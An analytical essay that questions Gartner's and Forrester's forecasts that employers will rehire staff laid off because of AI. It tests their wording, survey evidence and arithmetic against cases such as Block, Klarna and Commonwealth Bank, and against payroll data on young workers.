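Block's financial results are strong, but they are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) reports that adjusted operating income, a profit measure that leaves out restructuring and some legal costs, reached $923 million in the third quarter, up from $480 million a year earlier. *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), from the Taiwanese business news outlet 商傳媒, notes that Block spent 11% less on product development while gross profit rose 22%, and concludes that AI is making up for the departed staff. 24/7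 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) instead attributes almost all of the improvement in operating income to lending through Cash App. More lending can raise profits quickly but cause problems later, and Block's losses on loans and transactions grew by about 66% to $602 million. The safest conclusion is that the layoffs had not visibly damaged the business after eight months.

On 4 November, the day after it reported these results, Block began laying off more people but did not disclose how many. The cuts affected customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which relies on reporting by Business Insider. The notice to staff referred to "better tools" for routine tasks but did not mention AI. In February, Dorsey had defended a single large cut by arguing that repeated rounds destroy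 morale and trust. The latest public headcount, just under 6,000, dates from February, and the current number may be lower.

Block could rehire a good many people and still come out ahead. It recorded $495 million in restructuring charges for the February cuts and expects them to save $800 million to $900 million a year, so it would recover the cost in about seven months. The saving works out at roughly $200,000 per job. Suppose Block eventually refilled 30% of the 4,000 jobs, as in Gartner's forecast, and each cost a quarter more than before. The 1,200 new hires would cost about $300 million a year, leaving Block with at least $500 million of its annual saving. Gartner's forecast could thus come true at a company whose executives remained pleased with the layoffs. (This ignores any harm to the business in the meantime, which could be much larger than the wage bill.)

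### Which cases fit Gartner's wording

Klarna's first two home-based agents, Commonwealth Bank's 45 roles and Ford's 350 engineers add up to 397 apparent rehires. Probably none fits Gartner's wording, which covers only workers who were laid off because AI replaced them and then rehired by the same employer.

Commonwealth Bank comes closest to the rehiring Gartner forecasts. It named AI as the reason for laying off its own employees, then let the same people keep their jobs. But it cancelled the layoffs before they took effect, so it rehired no one. Klarna's agents had worked for suppliers, and the people it recruited in 2025 at most filled roles that others had lost. Ford rehired some engineers, but they are not known to have been laid off because of AI.

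The rehires that best fit Gartner's forecast were at Block, although the company has not reversed its cuts overall. The technical lead's teammates lost their jobs in a layoff that Block attributed to AI, and Block rehired them because it needed them. Even these rehires count only if "replacement by AI" includes premature cuts. The four known returns, one of which corrected a clerical error, are about 0.1% of the people Block cut. Others may have returned without posting about it, but Block would need to rehire about 1,200 laid-off workers by 2029 to reach 30%.

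## Earlier forecasts of rehiring, late 2025 to June 2026

Before Block took back its four employees, the research firms Forrester and Gartner had predicted rehiring on a far larger scale. Forrester expected employers to reverse half of all AI-attributed layoffs. Gartner expected half of the companies that had blamed AI for cuts to rehire, and in June 2026 it added a forecast of "up to 30%", which it applied first to roles and then to employees. These forecasts are for shares of different things: layoffs, companies, roles and employees. Neither firm has published a method for any of the figures.

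### Forrester's forecast for 2026

In its public summary, *Predictions 2026*, Gartner's competitor Forrester expects "half of AI-attributed layoffs to be quietly reversed", with the jobs returning offshore or at lower wages. Gartner, by contrast, expects rehiring to cost more. TechSpot dates Forrester's report to late 2025. Half of Challenger's US count of AI-attributed layoffs for that year would be about 27,000 jobs.

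ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring* quotes from Forrester's full report, which is for clients. Forrester predicts that employers will give much of the work to lower-paid people "under the guise of AI", and calls them "ghost workers". Its example is Amazon's checkout-free shopping technology, which, according to ITPro, relied largely on remote workers in India. An employer that hires ghost workers has reversed a layoff and has reason to hide it, so outsiders would struggle to check the forecast. The report's title suggests a deadline of the end of 2026, but the prediction itself has no date.

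According to ITPro, Forrester also noted that 55% of companies that cut staff in favour of automation regretted it. This figure may come from a survey that the software company Orgvue commissioned in early 2025. Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025) reports that 39% of 1,163 senior leaders had made people redundant because of AI, and that 55% of those leaders admitted they had made wrong decisions about those redundancies. ITPro presents Forrester's and Orgvue's findings as separate signs of regret, so it may be counting one survey twice.

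Orgvue's 55% is about 250 people, or 21% of those surveyed. Leaders who think they dismissed the wrong people or handled the process badly may still believe they needed fewer staff. Orgvue sells workforce-planning software, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

Forrester has some evidence of its own that employers cut too early. *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* describes weekly conversations with clients whose chief executives want to replace, say, 20% of staff with AI. When Forrester asks whether they have a mature AI application ready to do the work, nine times out of ten they say no. These clients came to Forrester to ask how to do it, and companies with working software have less need to ask, so the share without a mature application is probably lower among all employers planning such cuts.

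Forrester concludes that companies made most of these layoffs for financial reasons and blamed AI. That is a good reason to doubt that AI has taken over the work, but a weaker reason to expect rehiring. A company that cut jobs because it was short of money may not hire again until its finances improve, however badly its AI performs.

In January 2026, Forrester's *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* raised the forecast slightly, to "over half" of layoffs, without explaining why. Forrester also expects AI and automation to permanently eliminate 10.4 million American jobs by 2030, about 6% of the total. So it thinks AI will replace some workers, but that many employers have started replacing them too soon.

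### Gartner's move from abandoned plans to rehiring

Gartner's earlier forecasts were about employers that would drop planned job cuts before making any. In June 2025 Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2027 half of the organisations expecting to shrink their customer service workforce significantly would abandon those plans. In a poll of 163 customer service leaders that March, 95% planned to keep human agents. The poll is weak evidence for the forecast, because an employer can keep human agents and still dismiss most of them.

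That December, Gartner (2025) repeated the forecast alongside a new survey. Only 20% of customer service leaders in the survey reported that AI had reduced their headcount, and 42% of organisations were hiring for specialised jobs such as conversational AI designer and automation analyst.

Gartner seems to have first publicly forecast rehiring on 12 January 2026, but it gave no number. In a list of trends for heads of human resources, Gartner (2026) wrote that some organisations would need to rehire "for roles they've cut". It added that only 1% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 resulted from AI making employees more productive, but gave no source for this. The 1% may also exclude layoffs where AI replaced workers without making any of them more productive, such as when a chatbot takes over customers' questions from agents.

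Three weeks later, on 2 February, Gartner (2026) gave a figure, predicting that by 2027 "50% of companies that attributed headcount reduction to AI will rehire staff" for similar functions under different job titles. The 2025 forecast used the same percentage and year, but it concerned companies abandoning planned cuts, while this one concerns companies rehiring after making cuts. Two separate calculations could both have produced 50%, but the figures seem more likely to reflect a rough judgement of "about half". Commonwealth Bank withdrew its redundancies before they took effect, so it resembles the employers in the 2025 forecast more than those in the February one.

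The headline of the February release limits the forecast to companies that cut customer service staff, but the first sentence is broader and would also cover a bank that cut programmers. The headline probably reflects the intended scope, since both analysts quoted in the release work in Gartner's customer service practice and the only survey it mentions is of customer service leaders.

The 20% figure comes from that October 2025 survey. Gartner questioned 321 leaders, so about 64 had reduced the number of agents because of AI. Most of the others reported steady headcount while serving more customers. The published results do not show whether any of the 64 had rehired or planned to. The 50% is therefore a prediction about a fairly small group of employers, and the survey is evidence only of the group's size.

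Gartner's analysts gave two reasons for expecting companies to rehire. Emily Potosky said that AI "simply isn't mature enough" to fully replace human agents' expertise, empathy and judgment. She was describing the AI of early 2026, so this reason will weaken as the technology improves. Kathy Ross said that broader economic conditions, not just automation, had influenced most recent cuts. If so, some companies will hire again when business picks up, however well their AI works.

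The phrase about job titles makes this a forecast about refilling roles, but it leaves room to dispute what counts as a refill. A company that dismissed service agents and then hires a conversational AI designer probably hasn't refilled a role, because designing a chatbot is different work from answering customers.

### Half of the companies is not half of the jobs

The share of companies that rehire can be much larger or smaller than the share of jobs that are refilled. If ten firms each cut 100 jobs and five of them later refill 10 each, half of the companies have rehired, but only 50 of the 1,000 jobs (5%) have been refilled. If instead one firm cuts 1,000 jobs and refills 500, while nine others cut 10 each and refill none, only 10% of the companies have rehired, but about 46% of the jobs have been refilled.

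If all firms make equally large cuts, the share of jobs that returns equals the share of firms that rehire multiplied by the average share of cuts they refill. In the first example, that is 50% × 10% = 5%. Forrester's forecast is bold by the same calculation, because if only the 55% of employers who regret their layoffs reverse them, they will have to refill about 91% of the jobs they cut to bring back half of the total.

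Several outlets nevertheless reported the February forecast as a share of jobs rather than companies. Tom's Guide's *Half of AI job cuts will be reversed by 2027* makes this mistake in the headline, but the article correctly refers to half of companies. Kaplan's *Half Of AI Job Cuts Will Be Reversed By 2027, Gartner Says* ran first in Inc. and then in Inc. Arabia. It makes the same mistake in its headline and in a summary line about "half of all AI workforce cuts", but the article opens by referring to half of the companies. Editors often write headlines and summary lines, which may explain the error.

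Ellison writes in *The Great AI Rehire* that Forrester and Gartner "independently" concluded that companies will quietly reverse over 50% of AI-attributed layoffs by 2027. This combines the layoffs in Forrester's forecast with the deadline in Gartner's. Both firms predicted about half, but of different things, so neither forecast confirms the other.

Other reports changed the forecasts to say that the dismissed workers themselves would return. National Technology News did this in its headline, *50% of firms will rehire staff laid off due to AI* (2026), although the article goes on to give Gartner's wording about similar functions. In August 2026, *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) made the same change to Forrester's forecast and also put it in the present tense, as if the rehiring were already under way. HRD's *When AI redundancies backfire* more carefully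 reported Gartner's forecast as one about companies and customer service.

### Layoffs and attrition in customer service

In April 2026 Gartner (2026) published more results from its survey of 321 customer service leaders. It found that 31% had made frontline layoffs in response to AI or planned to by the end of March 2027. This is higher than the earlier 20%, probably because it includes plans. The leaders answered in September and October 2025, so some employers may have dropped their plans by April, as Gartner had predicted.

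Among leaders, 63% were shrinking their frontline teams by not replacing people who leave, and 75% were moving agents into entirely new roles within the service organisation. The 63% figure is hard to reconcile with only 20% having reduced staffing because of AI, unless it also includes plans or reductions with other causes.

Attrition, which is how Klarna shrank its workforce, leaves no laid-off workers to rehire. If a company doesn't replace 100 people who leave, attributes the cuts to AI and later hires 30 people for similar work, it counts as a rehiring company under Gartner's February wording. It doesn't count toward the September forecast, which covers only laid-off employees. Attrition was much more common than layoffs in this survey, so many companies could start hiring again without making the September forecast more accurate.

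### The May survey on layoffs and returns

In May, Gartner (2026) examined whether cutting staff produces a financial return. It surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025, all from organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue that were piloting or using AI agents, intelligent automation or other autonomous technology. About 80% reported workforce reductions, and the rate was nearly the same among those reporting higher returns from the technology as among those reporting modest gains or losses. Gartner concluded that reductions "may create budget room, but they do not create return".

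The 80% is four times the figure from customer service, but the surveys asked different employers different questions. A billion-dollar company that has reduced staff in any department could count towards the 80%. It is also unclear how many of these reductions were due to AI. longform.social's *AI-led job cuts don’t always mean stronger ROI* (2026), a repost of a news article, attributes all of them to AI initiatives. Angelo (2026), in *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think*, writes that many of the companies had reduced their workforce "irrespective of AI adoption".

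Most of the cuts seem to have been modest. Some reached 20% of staff, according to longform.social, but Helen Poitevin, a Gartner analyst who worked on the study, told Angelo that the cuts looked like a "one-time exercise by many in small amounts". She also said that some organisations had to rehire soon after cutting. Her remark is the closest thing to evidence of rehiring in Gartner's public comments on the survey, but it includes no figure.

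The equal rates are evidence against the idea that layoffs produce the returns from AI. If 140 of the 350 companies had high returns and 210 did not, and 80% of each group cut staff, then 112 of the 280 companies that cut staff had high returns, as did 28 of the 70 that made no cuts. Both shares are 40%, so companies that cut staff were no more likely to report high returns than those that did not.

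Companies that cut staff were also no less likely to report good returns. If layoffs were already doing serious harm through lost knowledge or expensive rehiring, those companies should have reported worse returns. The survey gives no direct support to Gartner's later warning that cuts will backfire. But the harm could take longer to appear, and some of the companies may have cut staff only a few months before they answered.

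A finding of equal rates can also hide real effects. Gartner's published result groups companies that cut 1% of their staff with those that cut 20%. Only about 70 of the surveyed companies made no cuts, so the survey could easily miss a real difference of ten percentage points. Companies also made cuts for different reasons, some probably because their software worked well and others because business was bad, so good and bad results can cancel out when combined.

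Gartner says the companies with better returns invested more in skills, new roles and ways for people to guide the technology. Such investment may be wise, but the survey cannot show that it caused the better returns, because a well-run company might both train its staff and choose better software.

The conclusion also depends on what counts as a return. The executives judged their own returns, and Gartner treats saved wages as "budget room", separate from a return. Block's shareholders would probably count an annual saving of $800 million as a return, and most accountants would agree if the company got the same work done for less money.

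### How the 2029 figure appeared

The 2029 forecast seems to have first appeared publicly on 1 June 2026 in *The Hidden Workforce Costs of AI*, an article on Gartner's website for heads of human resources. In it, Bansch and Coyle (2026) predicted that by 2029 employers would refill "up to 30% of roles displaced by AI", often at greater expense. On 29 June Gartner (2026) published an interview with Jan Bansch that referred to "up to 30% of employees displaced by AI" instead of roles. By September Gartner (2026) had dropped "up to" and was predicting 30%.

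| Date | Source | Share | What it is a share of | What employers will do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Gartner | 50% | Organisations planning large customer service cuts | Abandon the plans | 2027 |
| Late 2025 | Forrester | Half | AI-attributed layoffs | Reverse them quietly, offshore or at lower wages | None given |
| February 2026 | Gartner | 50% | Companies that attributed cuts to AI | Hire for similar functions under different titles | 2027 |
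| 1 June 2026 | Bansch and Coyle | Up to 30% | Roles displaced by AI | Fill them again, often at higher cost | 2029 |
| 29 June 2026 | Gartner | Up to 30% | Employees displaced by AI | Rehire them, often at higher cost | 2029 |

The June forecast of "up to 30%" gave only a maximum, so it would still be correct if employers rehired 3% of displaced workers, while the September forecast would be far too high. Gartner published no new evidence to explain the change from a maximum to an estimate. The writer may have dropped "up to" just to make the sentence cleaner, as writers often do.

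The change from roles to employees also looks more like loose wording than a new finding. In the interview, Bansch says that many early-career roles "may need to be rehired" and in the next sentence applies the percentage to employees. If Gartner was using the words interchangeably, the 30% probably began as an estimate of the share of roles that would be refilled, which would be much easier to meet than a forecast about rehiring the same people.

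Bansch also says in the interview that productivity gains from AI are leading to workforce reductions. In January, Gartner had attributed 1% of layoffs to such gains. Both statements come from Gartner's human resources practice, and both could be right, because AI improved a good deal between the first half of 2025 and June 2026, but Gartner gives no updated figure. The only survey in the interview found that 88% of 469 chief executives planned to spend more on AI, which doesn't help estimate how many workers will return.

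Gartner has estimated how many jobs AI will displace, but it has not publicly linked that estimate to the 30% forecast. According to longform.social, the firm expects businesses to automate about 6 million of the world's roughly 2 billion jobs between 2023 and 2029. If the June forecast refers to the same jobs, employers would refill at most 1.8 million of them. Gartner also predicts that AI will create more jobs than it eliminates by 2028 or 2029. Some of the new jobs may be similar enough to the old ones that employers or journalists describe filling them as rehiring.

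Gartner's February forecast about companies and its June forecast about roles are compatible. If all the companies had made equally large cuts and half of them rehired, those that rehired would need to refill an average of 60% of the jobs they cut for 30% of all the cut jobs to be refilled. If three quarters of the companies had rehired by 2029, an average of 40% would be enough. Gartner has not published an estimate of the share of cut jobs that a typical rehiring company refills, so its 50% figure for companies cannot be used to support its 30% figure for workers.

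## The September 2026 forecast and its four shifts

Gartner's release of 9 September 2026 forecasts that, of employees "laid off due to replacement by AI", 30% "will need to be rehired, often at a significantly higher cost" by 2029. The forecast appears twice in the release, in the same words. By late October, Gartner had shortened "will need to be rehired" to "will be rehired". Along with the forecast, the release gives a short argument and an alternative to layoffs. Most of the release describes four "shifts" that chief information officers should prepare for, but only the third has much to do with rehiring.

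### Gartner's argument in four steps

Gartner gives its reasoning in two sentences, which contain four steps:

1. Cutting staff may save money in the short term.
2. The cuts also deplete talent pipelines and erode institutional knowledge.
3. Labour force growth is flat or declining worldwide, so employers will compete hard for the people they need.
4. This competition makes recruitment, training and onboarding more expensive.

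The savings in the first step may not last even if an employer never rehires anyone. Gartner (2025) reported that nearly two thirds of large public organisations had announced cost cutting between 2023 and the second quarter of 2025, and that most of them had made three or more rounds of cuts. Repeated rounds suggest that the early savings were often too small or did not last, although a company may also cut again because its business has worsened.

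The third step is easy to misread because a labour force can keep growing while its growth rate declines. If a labour force of 100 million grows by 1% one year and 0.5% the next, it still gains about half a million workers in the second year. Employers will find workers scarcer only if demand for workers grows faster than the supply.

The four steps explain why hiring might cost more, but not why employers would have to rehire. An employer whose AI did all the old work well could lose its talent pipeline without needing to replace the people it laid off. Gartner's argument therefore also needs the assumption that AI will leave a good deal of work for people to do. The closest the release comes to this is a quotation from Tori Paulman, a vice president analyst at Gartner, who warns that deep cuts can leave a company less able to change its business and enter new markets as AI matures. But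 a company that hires for new markets is hiring for new work, so even if it took back former employees, it would not be restoring their old jobs.

Gartner also doesn't say what it is comparing the "significantly higher cost" with. Suppose an insurer pays a claims handler $60,000 a year, and the cost of recruiting and training one rises from $10,000 to $15,000. The insurer's hiring cost has risen by 50%, but its total first-year cost has risen only from $70,000 to $75,000, or about 7%.

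### Automation and amplification

In the Gartner release, Paulman predicts that executives will look back on these years and see that their worst mistake was treating automation as the goal, when AI's real promise was "workforce amplification". Automation here means doing the same work with fewer people, while amplification means getting more or better work from existing staff.

Suppose an insurer has 100 claims handlers who settle 10,000 claims a month, and an AI tool makes each of them 25% more productive. The insurer can settle the same 10,000 claims with 80 handlers, or keep all 100 and have the capacity for 12,500. The extra capacity is worth having only if the insurer can use it. It can't choose to receive more claims, so it would have to sell more policies, investigate more fraud or spend longer with each customer. A software company with years of unbuilt features could use the extra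 capacity more easily because it already has work waiting.

Many executives are not free to choose amplification. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), a blog post, Paulman told the trade publication Computerworld that more than half of Gartner's enterprise clients had received a savings target to meet through AI. An executive with such a target might agree with the release and still dismiss the 20 handlers, because spare capacity does not count as a saving.

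The best support for Paulman's view comes from his colleague Nate Suda, who explained in *Gartner*, a Computer Weekly article from the second half of 2025, why faster workers seldom lead to fewer workers. Suda said that eliminating roles requires a productivity gain of 30% to 65%, and that the gain in customer service, one of AI's most successful uses, is 14% to 34%. In theory, even a 14% gain would let a team do the same work with 12% fewer people. But Suda argued that a 10% gain for one team member often improves the whole process by only 1%, because the work still waits for someone else's approval or gets stuck at another stage. Redesigning the process to remove those delays often costs one to three times as much as the AI.

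These figures are more than a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since, so the 34% is probably too low now. The point about bottlenecks should hold up better, at least until AI can also approve and coordinate work.

### Two meanings of "talent remix"

Gartner's alternative to layoffs is a "talent remix", which Paulman describes as using AI to reshape roles and move workers from less productive work to new opportunities. For example, an insurer following this advice might move 20 spare claims handlers into fraud investigation. In January, Gartner had given the same task to heads of human resources.

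In the Computer Weekly article, Suda uses "talent remix" to mean something quite different, which is cutting staff in weak or ageing parts of a business to pay for a move into selling AI. Salesforce, for example, laid off 1,000 employees while creating 2,000 sales jobs for its new AI products. IBM said it had replaced some back-office roles but increased its total employment by investing in AI consulting.

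Layoffs of this kind also seem to have been far more common than replacement by AI. Gartner studied more than 241,000 "job events" from the first half of 2025. Suda reports that 79% had nothing to do with AI, 17% came from companies repositioning themselves in this way, and less than 1% were layoffs driven by AI productivity. Suda told readers that if their company was not moving into AI software, hardware or consulting, "this strategy is not your strategy". About ten months later, Gartner recommended a talent remix to CIOs in general.

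Paulman's version leads to no rehiring, because nobody leaves. In Suda's version, a company dismisses some people while recruiting others, and may well take back some of those it dismissed. If a Salesforce support worker lost their job and later got one of the 2,000 sales jobs, that would be a person rehire, but the old role would still be gone and the company would not have changed its mind about AI.

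### The first shift: extending what people can do

The first shift is towards AI that works alongside employees and strengthens their judgment, creativity and decisions. Gartner calls such a system a "toolmate". The technologies it lists for this shift include digital coaching, digital twins of employees (software models of individual workers) and emotion AI, which tries to infer people's feelings from signs such as their voice or face.

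In a contact centre, for example, a new agent takes a call about a complicated billing dispute while an AI tool listens and suggests what to ask and which rules apply. The agent then resolves a problem that would otherwise have gone to a senior colleague.

This is also Suda's example of how AI makes layoffs possible. If the tool makes new agents as effective as senior ones, the employer can manage with fewer or lower-paid agents. The same software can lead to helping workers or replacing them, and a CIO can learn little from the first shift about which will happen. The shift is also not directly related to how many laid-off people return.

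### The second shift: a workforce that adapts

Gartner wants employees to be able to keep learning and move between roles, which it distinguishes from merely adopting new tools. For example, an accounts clerk whose company installs software that matches invoices to orders has adopted AI after learning to operate it. To adapt, the clerk would use the time saved to check whether suppliers owe the company penalties for late delivery, which is a different and probably more valuable job.

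Gartner (2026) had made the same distinction in May, after surveying 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries. It concluded that most leaders mistake access to AI, or figures on how many people use it, for real change. Few companies seem to have got much further by the autumn. Torres (2026), in *CIOs unprepared for agentic workforce shift*, reports a Gartner survey in which 4% of technology leaders had plans to retool roles for a workforce that combines people and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Some of the other 96% may be changing jobs without a formal plan, but 4% is still very low for something Gartner regards as essential.

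Retraining is also expensive to keep up. Gartner said in June that the useful life of AI skills was shrinking to as little as two to five years, so a company that retrains its clerks in 2026 may have to retrain them again before 2029.

The second shift affects rehiring only by preventing layoffs. If the clerk moves to the penalties job, an employer has one fewer person to lay off and later rehire. That reduces the number of laid-off workers in Gartner's forecast, but gives no reason to think that 30% of them, or any other share, will be rehired.

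### The third shift: keeping context and judgment

The third shift matters most for rehiring because it describes the loss in the second step of Gartner's argument. As AI takes over more of a process, the organisation may lose the people who know why the process works that way. Gartner wants workers to understand the reasons for a procedure as well as how to carry it out.

An insurer's claims handlers might always telephone the customer before paying for repairs at one garage, because it once billed for work it had not done. If the written procedure doesn't mention this check, software trained on the procedure would pay the garage's invoices immediately, and nobody left at the insurer would know the check was missing.

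Such losses can be hard to see in an average. Habtoor Research's *Fired by AI, Rehired by Reality* (2026) argues that at IBM, Commonwealth Bank and Klarna, AI could easily handle the frequent, simple cases, but much of the legal, financial and reputational risk lay in the few that needed judgment. It concludes that companies "optimized for the wrong variable" when they measured success by the share of cases automated.

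For example, suppose the insurer's software handles 1,000 claims, of which 950 are routine. It gets 10 routine claims wrong, at a cost of $100 each, and 20 of the 50 unusual ones, at a cost of $5,000 each. It handles 97% of claims correctly, but the unusual claims account for $100,000 of the $101,000 in losses. If the insurer looked only at the accuracy rate, it would lay off its claims handlers, then want some of them back when it saw the losses.

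The number of handlers the insurer needs back depends on how long the unusual claims take. If they take as long as routine claims, they make up 5% of the old workload, and the insurer needs about 5% of its handlers. If they take eight times as long, they make up about 30%. Gartner's figure is therefore possible for a job with enough slow, difficult cases, but the release doesn't show that Gartner arrived at it this way.

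Habtoor Research's account is plausible, but it goes further than the companies' statements. Klarna admitted to lower quality but didn't say which customers were affected, and Commonwealth Bank never admitted that its voice bot had handled calls badly.

For the third shift, Gartner suggests conversational interfaces, decision intelligence platforms (software that helps people make and review decisions) and interfaces that AI generates as needed. These might record a reason that someone has already explained, but they would not have helped with the garage unless a handler had thought to mention it.

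A company can also lose this kind of knowledge without laying anyone off. Suda describes senior engineers and analysts who find it quicker to finish a task with an AI assistant than to teach a junior colleague to do it. The juniors then learn less, and the company sees less need to hire any. Rehiring laid-off workers would do little to help such a company, because it never trained the people it lacks. Suda recommends AI simulators in which juniors can practise difficult cases.

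### The fourth shift: making each use of AI cheaper than the last

In the fourth shift, companies go beyond everyday AI tools and build so that each new use of AI is faster, cheaper and safer than the last. Suppose a manufacturer spends $500,000 on a tool that reads supplier contracts, with $300,000 of that going to things later tools can share, such as access controls, connections to company records and a log of the AI's mistakes. A similar tool for checking invoices might then cost $200,000. It should also be safer, because the staff already know where the first one went wrong.

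Gartner's list of technologies fits this idea poorly. It includes AI-powered wearables and "vibe coding", which means describing software to an AI that then writes the code. Both could be useful, but Gartner does not explain how either would make the next project cheaper.

The fourth shift probably reduces rehiring, if it has any effect. An employer that finds its AI cannot handle unusual claims will compare the cost of improving the system with the cost of hiring people. It will choose the software more often as new tools become cheaper to build.

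### The Hype Cycle and the Trough of Disillusionment

Paulman says that early AI investments are reaching the "Trough of Disillusionment", a stage in Gartner's Hype Cycle. The Hype Cycle is a curve that Gartner has used since the 1990s to show how expectations of a technology change over time. Expectations rise after an early breakthrough (the Innovation Trigger) to a Peak of Inflated Expectations, then fall into the Trough as projects disappoint. They recover along a Slope of Enlightenment as people learn what the technology is good for, and level off at a Plateau of Productivity.

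Critics mainly object that the Hype Cycle presents one possible history as if every technology followed it. 3D television faded and never recovered, while smartphones spread without much of a slump. Gartner's analysts decide where each technology belongs on the curve, and the vertical axis has no unit that an outsider could measure. If a technology stays unpopular, the analysts can say it is still in the Trough or has become obsolete, so it is hard to imagine a result that would prove the model wrong.

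The chart may also influence what it describes. Crable (2025), in *Key Findings from the Hype Cycle for Future of Work 2025*, writes that buyers use it to decide whether and when to invest, and that vendors adjust their products and marketing to it. Crable writes for an analyst relations firm, which has reason to stress the chart's importance. But if even some buyers delay a purchase because Gartner has put a technology in the Trough, they help keep it there.

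Spending on AI shows no sign of a trough. In May, Gartner forecast that spending on AI agent software would grow from $86.4 billion in 2025 to $206.5 billion in 2026 and $376.3 billion in 2027. Companies can be disappointed with their first AI projects and still spend more on the next ones, so "disillusionment" is not in itself a sign that employers are giving up on AI and going back to people.

The 30% forecast fits poorly with the Hype Cycle. If the cycle holds, disappointed employers would have most reason to rehire while AI was in the Trough. By 2029, three years later, AI could well be on the Slope of Enlightenment, and employers would know much better which jobs it can do. Some employers would already have rehired by then, but those that had waited might no longer need to.

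It is also unclear how much readers could learn about the forecast from the full Hype Cycle report. According to the public outline of Gartner's *Hype Cycle for the Future of Work, 2024* (2024), its entries on individual technologies contain a definition, the business impact, what drives or hinders adoption, advice to users and, for some, sample vendors. An estimate of how many laid-off workers will return would not fit easily into this format, though the 2026 edition may contain more.

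### The companion forecast about companies that pocket the savings

Under the fourth shift, Gartner also predicts that by 2027, 75% of organisations that "prioritize capturing AI productivity gains as cost savings" will be "eclipsed by competitors ..." in innovation, modernisation and training.

"Eclipsed" could refer to revenue, profit, market share, share price or reputation, and a company can easily gain on one while losing on another. Gartner's *Forget Layoffs*, a web page on AI and headcount, suggests more specific measures for tracking the effects of AI, such as average labour cost per worker, sales conversion rate and average contract value. Using any of these would have made the 75% figure easier to check.

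Someone would also have to sort companies into those that keep the savings and those that reinvest them. Block, which cut its wage bill and then launched an AI product for other businesses, could go in either group.

The forecast could come true even if reinvestment had no effect on growth. In a market with four evenly matched companies, where one takes its AI gains as savings and three reinvest them, there would still be a 75% chance that one of those three grows fastest. If being eclipsed just means growing more slowly than a rival that reinvests, then across many such markets 75% of the companies that took the savings would be eclipsed by luck alone. A fair test would have to compare the average results of companies that took the savings with those of companies that reinvested.

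The deadline is also unclear. "By 2027" could mean the start of the year, less than four months after the forecast, or the end, less than sixteen months after it. Either is a short time for a training programme to affect a company's results, let alone for a rival to fall behind for lack of one.

### Paulman's 40% and what Gartner has not disclosed

Paulman also discussed Gartner's argument with the trade publications Computerworld and CIO Dive. According to SmarterArticles, Paulman told Computerworld that the 30% is an average across organisations of all sizes and that the figure for large enterprises is closer to 40%. The 40% is unconfirmed, because this account is second-hand and the release gives no breakdown by size.

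If Paulman did say this, and the 30% is a share of all laid-off employees, as the release implies, then large enterprises could account for at most 75% of the layoffs. At that limit, their rehires alone would make up the full 30%, because 40% of 75% is 30%, and smaller employers would rehire none of the workers they laid off.

If the 30% is instead an average of companies' rehiring rates, with each company counting equally, the share of laid-off workers who are rehired could be much higher. Say one large company lays off 1,000 people and rehires 40% of them, while nine small ones lay off 10 each and rehire about 29%. The average company rehires 30%, but 39% of all the laid-off workers are rehired, because most of the layoffs were at the large company.

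Gartner does not disclose a sample, a method or a probability for the 30% figure. It gave the size of its surveys in May, so the omission in September suggests that the figure did not come directly from a survey.

Gartner also doesn't say how many people the 30% is a share of. If "replacement by AI" means the same as the productivity layoffs in Suda's analysis, the group had fewer than 2,410 people in the first half of 2025 (less than 1% of 241,000 job events), and 30% of that is fewer than 723. CFO Brew's *AI layoffs more about repositioning than replacement* reports that such layoffs made up 1% of the total for all of 2025, and that most of those in the second half of the year were at only two companies. Challenger's count of AI-attributed layoffs for the same year was far higher, at about 55,000 in the United States alone. The group has surely grown since then, but if it was still concentrated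 in a few companies when Gartner made its forecast, a decision by one or two employers could move the rehiring rate far from 30%.

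## Testing Gartner's reasoning on talent, knowledge, labour supply and cost

Other researchers have found trends that Gartner's argument relies on: fewer young people are getting jobs in occupations exposed to AI, and employment in rich countries has almost stopped growing. Both findings support Gartner's case that good staff will be harder to find, but neither is a reason to expect employers to rehire the particular people they laid off.

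### Entry-level jobs and the talent pipeline

Gartner has published little evidence on talent pipelines. In May, Gartner (2026) reported that 40% of 110 human resources leaders had eliminated outdated roles, but readers can infer little from this about how many junior staff those leaders still had.

American payroll records provide much better evidence. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure, which is roughly how much of the work a large language model could speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Relative to its starting level, young workers' employment in the exposed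 occupations therefore ended 19% below that in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs after 2022, and this was at least as true in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* also attributes the decline mainly to fewer people moving into work from outside the workforce, as many new graduates do, and not to layoffs. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California that found signs of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

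This fits poorly with Gartner's argument that workforce cuts deplete the pipeline. Most of the missing junior staff were never hired, so they can't be rehired.

It is also unclear how much of the decline AI caused. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on government records, found that employment of 22-to-24-year-olds in the most exposed industries fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Changes in interest rates may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

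Education matters even more in the payroll data. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18% relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference halved to about 9%, and with further adjustments it could be due to chance. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so a slump in graduate hiring unrelated to AI would look like an effect of AI. But if AI is why graduates are struggling, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

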